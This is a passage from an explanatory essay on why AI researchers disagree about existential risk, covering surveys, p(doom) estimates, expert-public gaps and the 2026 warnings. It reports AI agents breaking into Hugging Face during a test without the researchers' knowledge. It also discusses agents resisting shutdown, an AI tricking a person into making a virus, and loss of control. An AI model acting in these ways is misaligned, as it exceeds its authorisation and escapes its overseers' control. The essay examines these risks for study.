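Most of the researchers also worry about other risks before extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named a risk to humanity's existence. Researchers' answers to a question that mentions extinction may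 therefore differ from what they worry about at work.

They also disagreed about what to do. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Opinion may have shifted since then. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results does not measure a trend.

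*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from late 2025, defined catastrophe much more loosely. It could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so a very expensive computer failure would count even if nobody died. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if AI development continued as usual.

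### The researchers who did not answer

Nine out of ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply, and their opinions could change the result completely. Suppose that only 20% of them would have given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar. The share among everyone invited would then be

0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 20% ≈ 23%.

If 60% of them would have done so, it would be about 59%. Both percentages are invented, and the survey cannot show which is closer to the true figure.

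At least one prominent sceptic, the former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He said in *Scientific American*'s *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outdo people at every task would exist, which many sceptics doubted. If others stayed away for the same reason, the survey overstates concern.

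Other gaps could have the opposite effect. Companies building the most advanced AI now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey, so its surveys probably under-represent their employees, who have given some of the most alarming recent warnings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people might expect powerful machines sooner, but that doesn't show whether they would fear them.

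Answers from an audience at Harvard University show how much self-selection can matter. Before a public event on AI and existential risk, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. Slightly different wording and a gap of more than two years may explain part of the difference, but such an event also attracts people who already take the risk seriously.

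### Why experts disagree

Technologists use "p(doom)" to mean a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%.

These numbers are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time limit, that some mean extinction and others a permanent loss of power, and that the estimates depend on assumptions about how institutions will respond. Hinton, for example, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He could believe this and still put the risk over a longer period at 50%.

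Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He reports that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. Only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, an AI's incentive to avoid being switched off.

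Field's experts were split between those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Samuel and Wiener had much the same disagreement in 1960.

More experts might worry about AI if they knew the arguments, but the link could also run the other way. Someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about its dangers, and a sceptic who finds the subject silly will not learn its vocabulary. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of experts and then compare how worried the two halves are.

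### Experts compared with the public

On most questions, experts are more positive about AI than other people are. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found less optimism on a similar question, but practitioners were still more likely than the public to take a favourable view (33% against 10%).

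They differ less over false information, which was among the most pressing concerns in both surveys. AI Impacts' respondents also worried about it more than about anything else. People who build AI therefore seem to share a concern that no famous film has popularized.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, made the most detailed comparison. They surveyed 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They judged how likely each was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which a negative likelihood means that people leaned towards thinking it would not happen. The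 table gives a selection:

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| escapes human control | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| controls hybrids of humans and technology | −3 | 0 | 27 | 41 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
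| determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| helps criminals who misuse it | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| favours certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |

Because each expert saw only 15 statements, the number of experts who rated any one of them was on average

119 × 15 ÷ 71 ≈ 25.

Individual ratings varied by roughly 65 points around the average, so an average of 25 ratings is uncertain by about 65 ÷ √25 = 13 points. Differences of less than about 25 points between the groups could easily be due to chance.

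The gaps in likelihood are larger for the three dangers most like *The Terminator*. Experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity, see people as a threat or escape control. The two groups gave almost the same answer for the danger most like the Borg, hybrids of humans and technology under an AI's control, and they roughly agreed about jobs and warfare. Experts thought it far more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups, and they probably saw more personal risk in that too.

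Bostrom's good-story bias predicts this pattern, in which the public finds dramatic dangers more likely than experts do and a dull one less likely. On average, the public rated the 71 developments as less likely than the experts did, so it did not simply expect more of AI. Portfolio reports a similar result from an American forecasting panel, in which the public expected less progress than experts did on 71% of the forecasts. But Brauner and colleagues did not ask what people had watched or read, so they cannot show that films produced the difference. The experts could also be wrong about the dramatic dangers.

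In Brauner and colleagues' figures, experts felt more negative than the public about AI destroying humanity, with an average of −81 against −43, although Brauner and colleagues write the opposite. The experts also thought it less likely. Both groups saw more personal risk in criminals misusing AI than in AI destroying humanity, even though the latter would kill them. Presumably, many people let the likelihood of an event affect their rating of its risk.

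The experts in this study were mostly academics, with a median of five years' experience, and 11 of the 119 said they had only a basic knowledge of AI. The group may think differently from people at the companies that build the most advanced systems.

### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it was much better evidence of concern about extinction than signing the 2015 open letter.

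The alarm then seemed to fade. According to a Bloomberg analysis reported by the Greek site Insider.gr, the people who predicted disaster appeared to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, while attention went to AI's economic effects. This resembles the pattern Downs described, in which public alarm about a problem rises and then declines.

The subject drew renewed attention in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

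Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, replied in support. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

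Others went further. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, whose earlier scenarios had included a gradual breakdown, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

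Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September that called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate AI models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told his staff that he was open to slowing down. The news agency ANI reported that Altman also agreed in public, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

Most of these warnings come from people who volunteered them, and researchers who think the risk is tiny have little reason to say so publicly when a colleague resigns. The letter's roughly 1,100 signatures show that many employees are worried, but not what most employees at any company think, because the letter includes no count of those who read it and disagreed.

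Company leaders also have something to gain and something to lose from warning about AI. A warning that a product might end the world makes the product sound powerful, and strict rules could be harder for smaller competitors to meet. A slowdown suits a company that is ahead better than one trying to catch up. But it could cost the leading companies revenue and investment, so self-interest does not fully explain why their heads would ask for one. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and his decision to leave a well-paid job supports that claim.

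Coxon also said that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately", according to IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Joy had suspected in 2000 that his colleagues were hiding their fear. Coxon's claim is secondhand, but if he is right, some technologists were more worried than their public statements suggested.

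### Why they changed their minds

Hinton had seen dangers in AI long before he campaigned about them, but he changed his mind about how soon they might arrive. When he left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. In 2026 he said people should be cautious because they had never before created beings that might soon be smarter than they are. He listed manipulating people through conversation, designing viruses and attacking computers among the ways such a system could do harm, and said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

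Bengio gives a similar account. IBTimes quotes him as saying that researchers had expected AI to take "decades or centuries", but that it might take only a few years. He worries most about systems that act on their own rather than only answer questions.

Joy had also changed his mind about timing, but he relied on a forecast, while Hinton and Bengio had working programs that could write, translate and answer questions. In 2000, Brown and Duguid had considered these tasks far beyond any computer. Joy's fourth explanation, the limits of real machines, implies that technologists would become worried once machines improved, and many did.

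The warnings of 2026 also cite what AI systems have done. The L.A. Times describes the break-in at Hugging Face by about 700 agents as partly what people worried about AI had long feared, because the agents did something dangerous to complete a task. Wiener had warned of much the same thing. The break-in is weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, because it shows that AI can do things its makers did not want, but not that it could defeat every attempt to stop it.

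Some of the worry is about gradual dependence on AI rather than a sudden attack. David Krueger, who heads a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times that people are handing AI more and more power as it automates more of the economy and society. This resembles the scenario in Kurzweil's book that had troubled Joy.

None of these people says that a film or novel changed their mind. This isn't conclusive, because anyone who wants a warning about AI taken seriously has good reason not to mention *The Terminator*. Fiction may also have made the idea familiar to them years earlier. But the best-known stories hardly changed between 2015 and 2023, while AI programs changed enormously, so the stories cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio became so worried when they did.

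### Those who remain unconvinced

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he still rejects their conclusion. All three understand neural networks, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain their disagreement. LeCun has long argued that the language models behind chatbots will not lead to human-level intelligence. This is a newer version of the argument from the limits of real machines, and it has become harder to defend as the models have improved. He could still be right, because a system can do very well on many tasks and still lack something important.

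Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the way people argue that AI could cause human extinction. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Her objection is fair when applied to an estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction, because if humanity survives the decade, the forecaster can say that survival was always more likely. Other parts of the argument are easier to test. Researchers can check whether AI agents resist being switched off or break rules to reach a goal, and a long run of negative results would count against the argument.

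Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could wipe out humanity with an engineered virus. He compares making one to building a Lego model without instructions, where the order, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right. He says that if designing such things were easy, designing drugs would be too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that people already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much smarter system might trick someone into making the virus for it.

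Xing describes how hard the work is for today's scientists and programs, while Larsen assumes a machine far better than either. Larsen's reply addresses how an AI might get access to a laboratory, but not whether the virus would work. Xing's objection covers only one of the routes Hinton listed.
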